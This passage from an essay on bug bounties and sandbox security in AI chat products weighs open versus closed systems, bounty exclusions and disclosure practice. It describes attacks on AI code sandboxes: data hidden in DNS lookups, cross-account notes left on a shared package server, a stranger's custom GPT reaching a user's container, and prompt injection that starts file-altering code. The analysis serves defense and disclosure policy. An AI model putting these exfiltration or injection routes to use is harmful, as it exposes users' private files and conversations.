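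Suppose a flaw is worth $1,000 to a good hacker and $10,000 to a bad one, and examining the closed system takes $2,000 worth of work. The good hacker would lose money on the closed system even without competition, so he chooses the open one. If an equally skilled bad hacker also chose the open system, he would win half the time and expect to make $5,000. He can make $8,000 on the closed system, where he has no competition. He therefore finds and abuses the closed system's flaw, leaving the open system's flaw to the good hacker, who reports it.

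Park and Park prove that closed systems also do worse in models with many hackers and systems, as long as enough hackers take part. They argue that the number needed is realistic. If many hackers each decide independently and an average of five choose a given system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 0.7%.

The result holds only if at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and the model doesn't cover whether the company fixes a flaw once someone finds it. In this model, being "open" can include welcoming reports, paying for them and promising not to sue researchers, as well as letting people read the system. By that standard ChatGPT's sandbox is only partly open, because anyone can read the files but OpenAI pays for very little of what people find in them.

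The theory gives some support to letting people explore, but it doesn't prove that a particular map did more good than harm. Park and Park note that nobody has rigorously tested the theory on real systems, partly because it's hard to know what would have happened if a closed system had been open.

### What the later leaks add

Figueroa told Dark Reading in 2024 that it was "a matter of time until something happens". The details of two serious leaks that came to light in 2026 only partly support his prediction.

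To find the DNS leak, Check Point Research needed to discover that the container could look up domain names, which any user could test with a line of Python. Hiding data in such lookups is a well-known technique, so the leak did not depend on secret details of the sandbox's design. Nothing in the published account suggests that the researchers used the folders Figueroa had described.

The package server supports his side better, because an attacker had to know that it existed and ran Artifactory, and exploring the sandbox is a natural way to learn this. But OpenAI couldn't have hidden the server from containers that had to install packages from it. TechRadar describes how containers belonging to different accounts could leave notes for each other on the server. That was the real mistake, and keeping the address secret might have delayed an attacker but wouldn't have separated the accounts.

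The 2024 maps are unlikely to have revealed either leak. DNS lookups failed in ChatGPT's sandbox in June 2024, and none of the maps mentions a package server. This doesn't prove that maps are harmless, since a criminal who used one would have little reason to disclose it.

The leaks are also mixed evidence for the value of outside research, since Check Point found both but OpenAI had already discovered the DNS problem itself. In both cases, data left through services that OpenAI had connected to the sandbox. No one took control of the host, so neither leak was the kind of breakout Figueroa had warned about.

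### What exclusions do to reports

Companies can save review time by excluding normal behavior from their bounties. If 500 people report that they can list files, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each report will need about 83 hours, or two working weeks. When OpenAI's program opened, Melissa Bischoping, a research director at the security company Tanium, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that such limits often help a company follow up on all the reports it receives. She added that an excluded problem may still be a priority for the company's own staff.

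False alarms add to reviewers' work. Ivers retracted his claim of a sandbox escape after talking to Willison, but a reviewer might have spent hours looking for another customer's files. In the OpenAI forum post *ChatGPT Model Providing Correct AWS External/Internal IPs & OAuth*, a user insists that ChatGPT revealed real private server addresses and a working access code, not hallucinations. A model can easily invent both, so someone would have to check them against real systems. The user also found the bounty rules vague, because they excluded model issues and this seemed to be more than a model issue.

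That confusion shows the risk of a broad exclusion. A researcher who reads that code execution inside the sandbox is out of scope may assume that anything found by running code is also out of scope. Rehberger could have made that assumption about the container that custom GPTs shared, but he reported it.

Figueroa's shared chat may be a missed opportunity of this kind, since he published no test of whether the second account was using the same container. In its rules, OpenAI told researchers how to prove an escape but gave them no similar test for a leak between accounts. He might have investigated further if the rules had listed such leaks as valuable.

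Exclusions can also lead researchers to publish their findings in blog posts, because they have less reason to keep quiet about something once a company has said it isn't a vulnerability. Figueroa's employer says in the same post that it publishes vulnerability submissions only with the affected company's written consent. The public may still get an incomplete account, as happened when legal restrictions limited Figueroa's post and he had to cancel the second part.

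Slow responses can have the same effect even when a finding is in scope. Rehberger published on Embrace The Red after OpenAI had stopped answering his questions and before it fixed the sharing. His post was useful to people still at risk because it advised users to delete sensitive files when they finished a task, and builders to turn off Code Interpreter in GPTs with private knowledge files. His approach roughly matches the good practice Hall and colleagues describe, in which the researcher tells the company first, gives it time to make a fix, and then tells everyone affected.

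A better rule would exclude running code and reading ordinary files, then list exceptions such as another person's data, passwords that work outside the sandbox, and files the company didn't mean to include. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty partly does this. It may pay for problems outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix, but OpenAI decides case by case, so researchers still have to guess which findings qualify.

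### Would a package list be enough?

A lot of exploration answers ordinary questions about which Python packages people can use, how long their files will last, and whether their code can reach the internet. The best list of ChatGPT's Python packages that Willison knew of was his own unofficial one.

Publishing such a list would barely weaken security, because any user can already print one from inside the sandbox. Developers would not have to explore the sandbox before they start work, and reviewers could quickly answer reports about files that are supposed to be there.

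A published list of approved contents would help security researchers spot unusual files. Carta and Gardner spent time on source code that Google had already approved. If Google had published such a list, they could have gone straight to whatever wasn't on it.

But Google would have to generate the list from the finished program, because a list of what its reviewers had approved would have left out the protos. Researchers would still want to check the list's accuracy, so documentation could replace only the exploration people do to learn about features.

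Good documentation matters most when a setting changes the risk, as with ChatGPT Work and its internet access. Willison called the difference between Work on a phone and Work in the desktop app "spectacularly unintuitive". Someone about to upload a payroll file needs to know about this difference first, and the documentation should explain it so that they don't have to rely on a software developer's blog.

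### Three tests applied to six cases

The competing positions suggest testing whether the finding crossed a boundary, whether the content was confidential, and whether the finding could harm anyone other than the person who made it. The table applies these three tests to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Did it cross a boundary? | Was the content confidential? | Could someone else come to harm? |
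|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal folder in ChatGPT's sandbox | No | No, OpenAI knowingly let users read it | Not on the evidence so far |
| Security protos in Gemini's sandbox | No | Yes | Only indirectly, if an attacker had another way in |
| Custom GPTs that shared a user's container | Yes, between one user's chats and a stranger's GPT | Yes, private files | Yes |
| Park's program that changed links in documents | No | No, it altered files and didn't reveal them | Yes, if a prompt injection started it |
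| DNS leak | Yes, from the sandbox to the internet | Yes, private conversations and files | Yes |
| Shared package server | Yes, between accounts | Yes, including Gmail data | Yes |

All three tests give the same result for four of the cases. OpenAI's internal folder fails every test, so OpenAI was right not to treat it as a vulnerability. The shared container, the DNS leak and the package server pass all three, and almost anyone would call them vulnerabilities.

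The protos clearly count as a vulnerability only under the confidentiality test. Carta and Gardner could not use the files to enter Google's systems, so "vulnerability" is a rather strong word for them. But Google had released something it wanted to keep private, and its build process might have released a more dangerous file in the same way. The finding deserved a report and a fix, even if not the same reward as an escape.

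Park's program, by contrast, exposed no secrets but could harm people. It ran entirely inside the sandbox, so it would not count as a vulnerability under a rule that includes only escapes.

Before it pays a bounty, OpenAI can reasonably want evidence that a prompt injection would start the program, but it needs less evidence to decide that the design is risky. eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", so a sandbox that is safe only when no injection succeeds needs another layer of protection.

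When the tests disagree, potential harm to other people should count most, because preventing it is the main reason to have a sandbox. This is also the hardest test to apply, since it depends on how an attacker might combine a finding with other features. Checking for an escape is much quicker, so it makes sense as a first filter for reports, as long as reviewers apply the other tests too.

The potential for harm can also change while the sandbox stays the same. In 2023, a user's chats shared a disk, which became a much bigger problem once OpenAI let users open GPTs written by strangers. A company therefore needs to review its exclusions whenever it adds a feature that brings in other people's instructions or files. ChatGPT Work is an obvious candidate for such a review because its sessions share a folder and its code can reach the internet.
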